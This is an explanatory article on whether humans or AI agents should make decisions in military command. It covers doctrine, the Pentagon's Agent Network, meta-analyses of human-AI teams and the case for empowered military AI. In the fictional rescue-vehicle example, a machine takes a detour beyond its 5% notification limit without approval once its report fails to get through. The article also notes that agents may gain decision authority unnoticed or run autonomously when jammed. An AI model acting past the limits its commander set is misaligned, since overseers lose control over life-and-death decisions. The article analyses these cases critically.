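# Human judgement or AI agents in military command, and the claim that AI can solve problems beyond human limits

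## Commanders, staffs and AI agents

Military command is an officer's authority to direct armed forces and responsibility for what they do. Commanders of anything larger than a small unit rely on a staff, a group of officers who gather information, develop plans and turn the commander's decision into orders. Armed forces now give part of that work to artificial intelligence. They began with narrow tasks, such as spotting vehicles in drone video, and have recently moved on to drafting plans and presenting options to commanders.

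There is disagreement over how large a role AI should have in military command. The human-centric view is that people should make the important decisions in war, not merely approve them, and use AI as an aid. The agent-based view is that AI can hold a decision-making role in command. Its supporters argue that war is becoming too fast and complex for people, and that AI will find strategies no person could.

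Command and control are different functions, though soldiers usually speak of them together. The Australian Defence Force's *Command* (2024) treats command as a lawful authority over subordinates that belongs to one individual, never to an institution or a group. Command sets the purpose and takes responsibility. Control directs the forces that carry out that purpose and adjusts their actions as circumstances change. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, point out that this division leaves open who, or what, performs each function. We can therefore describe a machine taking over some of the work without first settling whether doctrine allows it. The Australian doctrine does settle that question, holding that command depends on "actions only human beings can perform, despite the advance of technology".

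### One decision in a headquarters

Suppose a division orders one of its brigades, a few thousand soldiers, to take a bridge by morning so that the rest of the division can cross the river. The brigade commander starts with the commander's intent, a short statement that gives the purpose and desired end state but not the method. Subordinates follow it when the plan no longer fits. Here the purpose might be to get the division across, and the end state might be that by dawn the brigade holds a crossing the enemy's guns cannot reach.

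The staff's job is to work out how to carry out an order. The U.S. Army's *Staff Organization and Operations*, an older staff manual, lists seven steps: receipt of the mission, mission analysis, the development, analysis, comparison and approval of courses of action, and the production of orders. During mission analysis, the staff establish what the order requires, what they have to work with and what conditions they face, such as where the enemy is, how many boats are still afloat and when the moon sets.

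Then they develop courses of action, which are worked-out options for reaching a military objective with given forces. For the bridge there might be three: drive straight up the road at night, cross upstream in boats and take the bridge from behind, or land infantry on the far bank by helicopter. The Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* requires, among other things, that the options differ from one another and that each address all the tasks. Without the first requirement, a commander could be given three versions of the same road attack and have no real choice.

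Next, the staff play out each option against an imagined enemy who fights back. Soldiers call this wargaming, though it is much smaller than the wargames in which teams act out a whole crisis. It produces "branches", which are responses prepared in case events go differently, and "sequels", which are plans for what comes afterwards.

Many staffs compare courses of action with a decision matrix, and a later Army staff guide, *ATP 5-0.2-1*, includes an example of one. Typically, the staff choose criteria, score each course of action on every criterion, multiply each score by a weight and add up the results. Suppose the road attack scores 3 for speed and 1 for sparing casualties, while the boat crossing scores 2 and 3. With equal weights, the boat crossing wins by 5 to 4. If speed counts triple, the road attack wins by 10 to 9. The result changes because someone has judged speed to be more important,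 even though the facts about the river and the enemy are the same.

The commander then chooses a plan, the staff write the orders, and the plan begins to go out of date as soon as the brigade moves. *ADP 6-0* (2019), the U.S. Army's manual on command and control, states that no plan can cover every possibility and that no single person can keep up with all the decisions combat requires. The Army's remedy is mission command, in which subordinates make decisions themselves within the commander's intent. If a company reaches the river and finds the bridge in ruins but an undefended ford a kilometre away, its captain uses the ford without waiting for new orders, because the purpose was to get across. The Prussian general staff under Helmuth von Moltke worked this way in the nineteenth century, and the U.S. Army's regulations of 1905 warned officers against detailed instructions when the situation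 might change before an order arrived.

### Options, choice and responsibility

Arguments about military AI often fail to distinguish three jobs in military command. The staff produce options, the commander chooses among them, and the commander takes responsibility for the choice. The last two are separate because a commander can delegate the choice and keep the responsibility. The Australian Defence Force says that commanders may delegate responsibility for any of the tasks in a mission, but they keep overall responsibility and are accountable for what happens under their command, whatever they personally knew or did. Its example is a 2017 US raid in Yemen that killed an American serviceman and caused civilian casualties. The head of US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, told a public hearing, "I accept the responsibility for this."

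A claim like "AI will plan the battle" is hard to assess without knowing which job the AI would do. Software that drafts three plans for crossing a river is doing staff work, but if it also chooses the plan that uses boats, it is making a command decision. Whether software could ever be held responsible if people drown in the crossing is a legal and moral question that better planning would not settle.

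In practice, producing options and choosing among them overlap. Whoever draws up three options has already discarded others, and whoever sets the weights in the decision matrix strongly influences which one is chosen. Human staffs have always had this power, which is one reason for commanders to steer them early. In the Marine Corps process, the commander gives guidance on courses of action and sets the criteria for judging them before the staff begin their wargame.

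A person "in the loop" of an automated process must approve each action before it happens. A person "on the loop" watches and can intervene, but the system carries on unless the person stops it. Both phrases concern the moment of approval, so an officer can be in the loop and approve every action without having helped shape the options or having enough time to weigh them.

### From decision support to agents

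*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision support systems, software that processes data to help people decide, back to the 1970s, when they ran on decision trees that programmers built by hand. Machine learning has since replaced much of that handwork with training on data. Wood and colleagues place these systems in the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a model of decision-making from the US Air Force colonel John Boyd. The systems help people observe and orient by sorting raw intelligence into a coherent picture. They can also generate, evaluate and rank courses of action, which influences the decision itself. One of Wood and colleagues' concerns is that the way a system presents a choice can undermine a person's judgement of it.

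The best-known American system is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and sensor data and speeds up targeting. According to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), an Army corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that all US combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in each region of the world, were using it by March 2026. Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) reported over 100,000 users in September, up from about 50,000 in January, before that year's campaign against Iran.

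An AI agent has more latitude than a tool that only answers an officer's questions. It pursues a goal over several steps, choosing its own means and using tools such as database searches or other programs. In the generic design that Richard and colleagues describe, a model does the interpreting and reasoning, a memory keeps context between sessions, and an "orchestrator" breaks the task into pieces and can pass them to other agents.

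In one of their imagined scenarios for a planning staff, commanders give the system a campaign objective. It assigns supply, strike options and intelligence collection to three subagents and combines their results into courses of action. When the enemy moves or the weather changes, it reorders its priorities and revises the options without being asked. Richard and colleagues argue that such a system already holds some of the right to decide, because it selects which sources to query and so determines what the commander has to reason from. They add that authority can shift in this way without anyone in the organisation deciding that it should.

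An AI agent that is given a goal and left to choose the means is much like a captain working under mission command. But the Army makes mission command conditional on competent subordinates, mutual trust and a shared understanding of the purpose, and it trains people for years to develop these. It is far from clear what their equivalents would be between a commander and a piece of software.

### Agent Network

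AI agents in headquarters are now official US policy. Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the armed forces to become an "AI-first" fighting force in the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The memorandum, dated 9 January, set up seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single accountable leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration due within six months. Hegseth wrote that "speed wins", and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how reliably an AI system does what its makers and users intend.

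One of the seven projects is Agent Network. Its remit in the memorandum is "battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. The Department of War launched the network on 25 June 2026. According to the launch announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the project with the Pacific, Southern and European commands. Part of the technology comes from Palantir and from Lumbra, a company led by former soldiers and intelligence officers. The department says that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and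 that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

So the department lets agents help produce options but keeps choice and responsibility with people. This is a real limit, but it may be narrower than it sounds. The explicit assurance is about targets, while the project also covers campaign planning, where software influences commanders through which options it shows them and which it leaves out. An agent that reduces a large amount of intelligence to a few options in seconds has left a great deal out, and the department did not explain in its announcement how the agents do this. The person's exact role is also unclear. MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, described the agents as "human-supervised", which could mean a person in the loop or on the loop.

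Some doubts concern the agents themselves. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* cited Vishal Sikka, a former board member of the software company SAP, who argues that a language model can do only so much computing per token (a fragment of text) and so must make mistakes on tasks that need more. Agents can spread a hard task over many steps and call on other programs, which weakens his argument as a claim about the limits of what they can do. It is a better argument against trusting quick answers to hard questions, and Agent Network promises quick answers.

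A defence intelligence security official from outside the project told Defense One that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge. The Pentagon's AI chief told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) that the department had more than 60,000 agents by May, on a general-purpose platform whose uses include looking up statutes.

The department has promised "rigorous testing" of Agent Network, but Richard and colleagues doubt that existing methods can deliver it. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, all of which agents weaken. For instance, testers normally assume that the system in the field is the one they tested, but an agent that accumulates memory is a somewhat different system a week later. Richard and colleagues base their argument on how agents work and ran no experiments, and they acknowledge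 that classified programmes may have filled some of the gaps in testing.

Since June, related American projects have multiplied. In July, the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) described COA-GPT, an experimental program meant to cut planning from days or hours to seconds. The Air Force has also run planning experiments. In October, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that an Army Cyber Command task force had "mapped out" a network-protection team of agents, though that is still well short of fielding one. In December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on plans for a new command, which Hegseth had proposed two months before the memo. Richard and colleagues write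 that multiple militaries in other countries are developing, or may soon develop, capabilities comparable to Agent Network.

### Two questions

The dispute over AI agents in command is about who should decide and who decides better. Who should decide is a question of authority, law and responsibility, which no planning contest could settle alone. Experiments can help show who decides better at a particular task under particular conditions. People can combine their answers to the two questions in any way. An officer might grant that software would have found a ford sooner and still insist that a person give the order to cross. Another might have no objection in principle to a machine giving that order but think present agents too unreliable. The first answer can still depend on the second. If machines came to decide much better than people, keeping the decision in human hands would lead to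 avoidable deaths, and defenders of human command would have to justify accepting them.

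## The view that people should stay at the centre

The human-centric view contains three claims that need different kinds of support. The performance claim is that people, with AI to help them, decide better than machines would, which experiments can test. The moral claim is that people ought to make the decisions that get other people killed, even if a machine would decide equally well. The legal claim is that a superior or a court must be able to hold somebody to account for each decision. The legal claim depends on what the law requires, and on whether anyone could hold a machine, its maker or its user responsible.

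Officers may plan better than software today, but if software overtakes them, the performance claim will no longer be a reason to keep them in charge.

Some defenders of human command hardly rely on the claim that people perform better. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an article on AI and mission command, concedes that people are not fundamentally better decision-makers than machines, since they make mistakes and break laws. It defends human oversight mainly because a court can convict and punish a fallible commander but not a robot. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues for human judgement starting from a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009, and the title itself acknowledges human error.

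### Who holds the view

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) argue in *AI Command and Staff* that AI may help with control but cannot take over command. They base this on a distinction in U.S. Army doctrine between the "art of command" and the "science of control". The art of command means exercising authority through timely decisions and leadership, which draws on experience, intuition and a feel for morale. The science of control consists of the procedures, information systems and communications that help a commander understand the situation and carry out the mission.

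Wilcox and Metcalf argue that people should stay at the centre partly because good commanders have an emotional bond with their troops and so know what a unit can bear. They add that good staff officers "own" a problem because soldiers' lives depend on their work. War also keeps producing situations without precedent, which they think call for abduction (reasoning from a surprising observation to its best explanation), an ability they say current models lack. They want planners to think a problem through before asking the software about it, and to stop using the software when they begin to lose their understanding of the plan.

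The bond with the troops could support either the moral claim or the performance claim. The performance claim needs evidence, since attachment to a unit might also lead a commander to hold that unit back when the plan needs it. Wilcox and Metcalf draw their evidence from wargames at the U.S. Army War College and call it anecdotal. They also say the technology will improve, and they present their doubts about AI agents as applying to the near term.

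Anthony King, a professor of war studies, has made the fullest academic case for this view. In *AI At War* (2023), he argues that command decisions take judgement because they require interpreting very different kinds of information and balancing political against military considerations. He points out that even Google and Amazon, with all their data, do not expect algorithms to make their executives' strategic decisions. He sees AI as a new form of military intelligence that lets commanders see more of the enemy. The article *Digital Targeting* supports this with evidence that armed forces have used AI mainly to process data for intelligence and targeting. In *AI, Automation, and War* (2025), King concludes that AI will not replace human commanders.

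The record is good evidence of what armed forces have wanted from AI so far, but weaker evidence of what AI can do. Part of King's technical argument is also out of date. In 2023 King wrote that a machine-learning program becomes useless at the tiniest change in its environment. That was a fair warning about a program trained to spot one kind of vehicle, but it applies much less to the general-purpose models now in headquarters, which can work on tasks they weren't specifically trained for.

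Jon Lindsay, a former US Navy intelligence officer writing for Georgia Tech (2026), argues that AI makes people more important in war, and better software would not weaken the argument. Lindsay separates prediction, which AI improves, from judgement, which means deciding what to predict and what to do with the answer. Lindsay says people have values and commitments about how things turn out, while AI systems have none, so more prediction creates more need for human judgement. In the river crossing, a program might forecast how many soldiers would die on the road and how many in the boats, but somebody has to decide how many lives an hour's delay is worth.

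This argument is convincing about who should set the aims, but it less clearly covers each later choice. Once a commander has fixed the weights in a decision matrix, choosing the highest-scoring option is arithmetic. A defender of human command would need the further premise that commanders often discover what they value only when they see the actual options, so nobody can fix the weights fully in advance. That premise seems true of hard cases.

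Official policy also tends to favour keeping people at the centre, though its wording is often weaker than it seems. Hill and Gerras, two professors at the U.S. Army War College who reject the human-centric view, quote Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy secretary of defense, from November 2023: "There is always a human responsible for the use of force. Full stop." Taken literally, her statement is about legal responsibility, and a commander can be legally responsible for a strike that a machine chose.

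American policy has changed since then. In June, Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* that the president had directed the armed forces and security agencies to adopt AI faster. By July, a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The same month, Tan (2026) complained in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

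British defence policy describes its approach as human-centric. The British Army's *Leading in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* tells leaders to treat AI as a partner that amplifies human abilities rather than replacing them. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Won't Replace the General* (2025) draws on interviews with defence practitioners, legal experts and people leading the adoption of AI. Despite its title, it forecasts considerable upheaval, with AI likely to change command posts, operating concepts and even how soldiers see themselves. Such interviews show what informed people expect, but they do not compare human decisions with a machine's.

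### The "humans with AI" argument

Many people who hold the human-centric view think nobody has to choose between the officer and the machine, because the two together will beat either. Hill and Gerras trace the popular version to Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School, who tells managers that AI will not replace people, but people with AI will replace people without it. They reconstruct the military version in four steps:

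1. People have valuable decision-making abilities that machines cannot and will not copy.
2. Machines have valuable decision-making abilities that people cannot and will not copy.
3. People and machines together have a larger set of abilities than either has alone.
4. Therefore people and machines working together will outperform either working alone.

The opening premise is contentious because "will not" is a prediction about all future machines. Hill and Gerras doubt it but grant it for the sake of argument, because the conclusion would not follow even if it were true. A team with more abilities could do more if it always used the right one at the right moment, but its performance also depends on how much is lost in combining them. People need time to read a machine's advice, and they sometimes accept bad advice or overrule good advice. Hill and Gerras worry most about time and expect people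 to become a bottleneck in fast, high-intensity war, but the conclusion can fail even without time pressure.

Suppose an officer and a program each judge whether a photograph shows a real tank or a decoy. The officer sees the program's answer and makes the final call. When they agree, there is nothing to settle. When they disagree, one of them must be right, and the officer has to work out which. So:

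team accuracy = P(both right) + *s* × P(they disagree)

Here P means probability, and *s* is the share of disagreements in which the officer picks the right answer.

Suppose the program is right 90% of the time and the officer 70%, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 63% of the photographs and they disagree on 34%. An officer who always picked correctly between the two answers would bring the team to 97%, which is the potential gain behind the "humans with AI" argument. But the program is right in 27 of every 34 disagreements, or about 79%, so the officer has to pick correctly more often than that to improve on it. An officer who picks correctly 70% of the time brings the team to only 87%, compared with 90% for the program alone.

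The officer therefore adds something only by judging the program's advice more reliably than someone who always trusted it would. It also matters whether the officer has independent information. Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?* warns that human oversight may be illusory when the person relies on the same inputs as the machine. In the tank example, an officer who knows the battlefield only through the program's summaries will tend to make the same mistakes as the program, and so will catch fewer of them.

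### Tests against the better partner

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, collected the experiments that could test the conclusion. They started from 5,126 papers and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment had to measure people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments gave 370 comparisons, which they put on a common scale, Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

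The pairs did better than people alone, by 0.64. This supports Lakhani's slogan, which compares people who have AI with people who do not. The four-step argument ends with the stronger claim that the pair also beats the machine, but on average the pairs did worse than whichever partner was better alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

The average combines opposite results, depending on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the pair beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same design and an equally accurate AI on several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. In classifying photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time,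 the AI 73% and the pair 90%.

If we assume two possible answers and independent errors, the formula gives rough estimates for both tasks. With the hotel reviews, the AI was right in about 69% of disagreements, and people's final choices were right in about 60%. With the birds, people's own answers were right in about 61% of disagreements, and their final choices were right in about 86%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. This is a problem for the "humans with AI" argument, which was supposed to hold whether people or machines were better. Giving a person the final say seems to help mainly where people were already better than the AI.

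The kind of task also mattered. The pair scored 0.27 below the better partner when participants chose from a fixed set of options, but 0.19 above when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image. That gain rests on only 34 comparisons and could be chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work divides more naturally, with the person supplying the idea and the machine filling in the routine parts.

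In a headquarters, drafting courses of action is closer to creating, and choosing among them is deciding. If the pattern carried over, pairs would do best at staff work and worst at the commander's choice, which is where supporters of the human-centric view most want a person. It may well not carry over. The experiments tested doctors, crowdworkers and students, among others, and scored them on measures such as accuracy. A commander faces an enemy who is trying to cause mistakes, and there is often no agreed way to score the commander's decisions.

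These studies are also dated, since the newest came out in mid-2023 and most tested older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. They used AI agents to find and read the papers and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026 they had gathered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. The results followed the same pattern. Pairs beat people alone by 0.53, which would put the average assisted person above roughly 70% of unassisted ones if scores follow a bell curve. Pairs did worse than the better partner alone by 0.35, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.52.

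The figure of 0.35 comes from only 171 comparisons in 54 experiments, because most researchers never measured the AI alone. Without the outliers, the effect shrinks to 0.20 but is still negative. The intervals for 2024 and 2026 overlap, so they don't show that teamwork with AI has got worse. People checked the AI agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. The agents included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so the results probably lag well behind the best current models.

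More recent models would not necessarily make the human-AI pairs look better, because a stronger model also raises the score of the AI working alone, which is one of the scores the pair has to beat. In the generative AI studies, the AI's lead over people was already wider on decision tasks than on creative tasks. If the relationship in the 2024 data persists, progress in AI will move tasks from the group where a human final say helps to the group where it hurts.

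### Better-designed teams

The best reply is that the 2024 analysis mostly covered one way of organising a team, perhaps a poor one, so its results are not evidence against better-designed teams. In more than 95% of the arrangements, the machine gave advice and the person made the final decision.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 studies and found that participants usually had very little chance to learn. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers had been right, so people could hardly discover when to trust the AI.

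Only 10 of the 74 studies included conditions with such feedback. When the AI explained its answers, the pair beat the better partner by about 0.3 if participants got feedback, but did worse than the better partner by 0.31 if they didn't. An explanation may make bad advice as persuasive as good advice until people learn from experience to tell them apart. But the positive result rests on 24 comparisons, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so there may be no real benefit. No study had varied the feedback while keeping everything else the same, and Berger and colleagues say such experiments are still needed.

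They also note that feedback teaches people little when it is noisy or late. In war it is often both. A commander might order one contested river crossing in a career, learn the result days later and never find out how the other route would have turned out. Exercises and simulations can give faster feedback, and an army could use them to teach officers where a particular system goes wrong. But the officers would be learning how the system behaves in a simulation, and it may behave differently against a real enemy.

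Another design gives neither people nor AI the final say. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes how researchers combined over 40,000 diagnoses from people and AI models on more than 2,100 realistic written cases. The mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only people or only machines, because people and AI made different kinds of error that tended to cancel out. Berger and colleagues consider such gains well documented when people and AI judge independently and their answers are combined statistically.

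A headquarters could do the same with estimates, for example of whether the enemy has mined the bridge. This supports combining humans with AI, but it supports the human-centric view less clearly. In a pooled judgement, the officer's estimate is one of several, and a formula produces the answer. If the officer may overrule the formula, the problem of the final say returns.

The remaining option is to split the work so that each partner does the part it does better. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate subtasks in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily have arisen by chance. In the 2026 data, teams with some division of labour did better than other teams when compared with the better partner working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a hypothesis for future experiments, because they tested many such features and studies that divide the work may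 differ in other ways too.

The reply works, but it weakens the claim from saying that people and machines together *will* outperform either alone to saying that they *can*, in the right arrangement. Anyone who makes this claim should describe the arrangement before the results come in, because otherwise any team's failure can be blamed on bad design. A fair test would also have to include the machine working alone, or it could only show that AI helps officers, which few people dispute.

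### Human command, AI-supported control

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) describe an arrangement they sum up as "human command, AI-supported control". A person sets the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and the machine works out how to carry out the mission. A Hudson Institute report had already used nearly the same formula for Mosaic Warfare, a concept from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. Hepworth and colleagues base their version on mission command, with the machine as the subordinate.

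They offer it as a replacement for "meaningful human control", the standard that has dominated the debate about autonomous weapons. Definitions of that standard usually require trained operators with clear information and enough time and means to intervene, a predictable system, and accountability from design to retirement. Hepworth and colleagues object that close supervision needs a data link, which an enemy can jam, and gives up the speed for which armies want autonomy. In *Trust in AI*, the British defence institute RUSI likewise calls insistence on meaningful human control an inadequate response to how widely and quickly AI is spreading through command.

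In a fictional example, a soldier lies unconscious and needs surgery, but enemy air defences keep the rescue aircraft away. The commander turns to an uncrewed ground vehicle, which offers three routes: a fast one over open ground, a partly covered track, and a well-hidden but slow and steep path. The commander asks how changes in speed would affect the risk of detection, then picks the partly covered track and puts concealment ahead of speed. The vehicle must report if its exposure rises above normal limits. If it has to take a detour that adds more than 5% to the journey, it must notify the commander and recommend what to do.

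The vehicle raises more dust than expected, so it slows down, which adds 2–3% to the journey, and reports this to the commander. Then a fallen tree blocks the track. The detour would add 7%, so the vehicle reports again, but the message does not get through. It takes the detour anyway, because the purpose is to save the soldier, stay hidden and avoid delay. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

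For most of this story, the machine drafts the options, and the commander explores the trade-offs, chooses and sets the limits rather than just approving a plan. The 2026 data tentatively favour teams that divide the work in this way. Soldiers may also be more willing to accept them. Hepworth and colleagues cite a study by Lushenko and Sparrow in which US military cadets were more willing to deploy in teams where people directed machines than in teams where machines directed people. The study does not show how well such teams fight.

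The fallen tree is the difficult part because the order covered a long detour but not a broken link, so the vehicle had to infer what the commander would have wanted. Hepworth and colleagues see this as disciplined initiative, which armies want from a good subordinate. But it was also a decision about a wounded soldier's life that no person made or approved beforehand. The inference is correct in the story, but if the detour had led into an ambush, the human part of the decision would have been the earlier choice to send the vehicle under those orders.

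The arrangement therefore depends on whether the machine has understood the commander's intent, and Hepworth and colleagues admit that nobody has a good way to measure that. Researchers have mostly used questionnaires to measure how well people understand machines, but they have not agreed on a definition of a machine's understanding of people. Hepworth and colleagues want engineers to build legal and ethical limits into the system and to test and certify it before the operation, and they want commanders to train with it in realistic conditions. They accept that the trust would run only from the commander to the vehicle. They ran no experiment, so it is unknown how such a team would compare with a person or a machine working alone.

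The line between command and control is also easier to draw for one vehicle than for an army. If a vehicle has to bring a casualty to hospital, choosing the route is clearly part of execution. But executing a mission to get a division across a river includes deciding which brigade takes the heaviest losses and whether to shell the town on the far bank. A commander who set only the purpose and the limits could leave both decisions to the machine. Supporters of the human-centric view would have to count these decisions as command, and the limits would have to be detailed enough to reserve them for the commander.

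## The view that AI can be an actor in command

People who hold the agent-based view would let a machine make some of the decisions that the human-centric view reserves for the commander. They differ over how many, and most would keep a person in charge somewhere. But they all treat AI as an actor in command rather than only a source of advice.

An actor pursues a goal without a set procedure, does things that change the world, and adapts when the world changes in response. In *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff (2026) describes how the anti-collision system on airliners falls short of this. When two aircraft come too close, it tells one pilot to climb and the other to descend. It has a goal, and people obey it, but it always works out its instructions by the same rules. By contrast, an AI agent that sends a drone to look for a ford and, when the drone does not come back, asks an infantry patrol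 to look instead is an actor in the full sense.

A machine can meet this definition without being conscious or having any authority. An agent needs skill to find a ford and work out which soldiers to send, but whether the soldiers have to go depends on its standing, meaning its recognised right to give orders, make promises or answer for what happens. An agent does not gain standing by becoming more skilled.

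### A ladder of roles

An actor in command could have several different jobs. The brigade that has to take a bridge by morning shows how they differ.

| Role of the AI | What it does in the river crossing | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Marks possible fords on aerial photographs | What to do about them |
| Staff officer | Drafts three ways across and estimates the losses for each | Which way to take |
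| Subordinate given an intent | Receives the task of securing the far bank by dawn and directs a dozen uncrewed boats to do it | The purpose, the limits and whether to send it |
| Commander | Chooses the brigade's plan and gives orders to companies of soldiers | Whether to put it in command, and what the wider operation is for |
| Strategist whose plan the commander carries out | Tells the brigade to attack a different bridge, for reasons nobody on the staff can follow | Whether to go along with it |

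The ladder ranks the roles by how much of the decision comes from the machine, not by formal rank, so even in the last row a colonel still signs the orders. An article in Military Strategy Magazine mentions speculation that commanders may become the agents of advanced AI systems in this way. In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) ask whether an officer would stake thousands of lives on a plan that looks doomed. Pilots already carry out a machine's decision when they obey the anti-collision system. Its designers could check its warnings against ground radar, but nobody can check a campaign plan like that before trying it.

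Subordinates and staff officers also differ in more than rank. In Small Wars Journal's *Decision Dominance in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025), John Herrman, a retired US Army colonel, recalls the evacuation of Americans from Sudan in 2023. The only usable airport in Khartoum was blocked, and for days every conventional option failed. Then a joke about the film *Planes, Trains and Automobiles* prompted the contracting team to look for trains, buses and boats. They found a bus to the coast and boats to Saudi Arabia.

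Herrman thinks an agent could have searched live transport data and produced such routes in seconds. It probably could have, if someone had given it the purpose of getting people out of Sudan. If its task had been only to find flights from Khartoum, it would have kept searching for flights and found none.

### Staffs made of agents

Most of the detailed proposals put AI in the staff officer's role. In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, Jensen and Strohmeyer consider the modern American staff, which they trace back to Napoleon, too slow and vulnerable to an enemy such as China that plans to attack decision networks with missiles, jamming and cyberattacks. They want smaller staffs in which agents combine intelligence, refine threat assessments and recommend actions. They prefer the design they call Adaptive, in which people and agents keep revising the plan together, to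 two others they call Networked and Relational.

Jensen and Strohmeyer still want experienced officers to check the agents' recommendations and take over if the networks fail. That would be hard for a small staff, especially since officers who no longer do the work every day may not be able to take it back in the middle of a battle. In The Conversation's *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025), Jensen would address this by changing how armed forces educate officers, who would learn how agents work and even how to build them. Without this change, Jensen expects headquarters to keep adding people as problems get more complex.

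Other officers and companies make similar proposals. In *Beyond Linear Planning*, Liikola and Blomvall (2025) want systems of several agents to change how staffs plan operations. Writers in War on the Rocks expect agents to represent planners, logisticians, intelligence officers and operators within a few years. Several of these forecasters have a commercial interest in agents. Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, which sells agents to the Pentagon, and the Pentagon's AI office supported the research with Jensen. Herrman co-founded a company that makes planning agents. Their forecasts may still be right, but these interests are a reason to want independent tests.

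Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) describes a future staff in which agents make the first attempt at interpreting events and proposing a response, while people set the intent, apply judgement and "own the risk". The company also promises that agents will "deliver every option" before the enemy acts. This is not credible, because no staff or program could list every way to cross a river against an enemy who is also coming up with new ideas, and the best option depends partly on what that enemy does.

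The company expects some systems to work with full autonomy for long periods when jamming cuts their communications. An agent serving as a staff officer could therefore become a commander because a radio link failed. Anyone who wants to limit an agent to one role has to decide in advance what it may do when nobody can reach it.

Herrman proposes making AI an "accountable member" of the staff, as armies once added artillery and intelligence officers. An army can inspect an AI program's records, retrain it or switch it off, but Herrman does not explain how it could be accountable in the way an artillery officer is.

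### The case for empowered military AI

Hill and Gerras (2024) see a role for AI at much higher levels of command. They use the term "empowered military AI" for AI that makes lethal decisions independently. The term is broad enough to cover both a drone that picks its own target and a system that runs a campaign, but they clearly mean to include the decisions that generals make. In the first article of the series, Gerras and Hill argue that military AI is poised to make better decisions than even the most experienced human commanders.

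Hill and Gerras are right to insist on separating "we should not do it" from "we cannot do it". The first is a moral judgement and the second is a claim about technology. People who dislike the idea of machines that kill may be too quick to believe that such machines won't work.

Perhaps AI will run into some inherent limit that keeps people at the centre of military decisions, but Hill and Gerras feel confident that it will not. They give three reasons:

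- Human biology limits human judgement.
- People in the loop will fail in a fast, complex war.
- Rival states have strong motives to build empowered AI.

Only the point about biology has much to do with what AI can do. Failures by people in the loop would show that one way of sharing the work between people and AI goes badly, and strong motives among rivals would show that somebody will try to put AI in command.

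Hill and Gerras point out that people are limited by their biology, since they tire, forget, get emotional and perceive the world through imperfect senses. They add that people easily recognise intelligence below their own but have no experience of intelligence greater than that of the best physicists. In their view, the range of human intelligence is so narrow that next to an advanced AI "Einstein and the village idiot will be indistinguishable".

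All this shows that human judgement has limits, but not how far a machine could exceed them in war, where some of the difficulty doesn't come from limited mental ability. If an enemy commander has not yet decided whether to defend a bridge, even a very capable machine cannot discover the decision, because it doesn't exist yet. Machines also depend on sensors that an enemy can blind and data that an enemy can fake.

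Besides, armies already use staffs, maps, records and computers, largely to get around the limits of what a single officer can notice or remember. Hill and Gerras reply that technology amplifies people without making them superhuman. They may be right, but a machine would still have to outperform a well-equipped headquarters, which is harder than outperforming one tired general.

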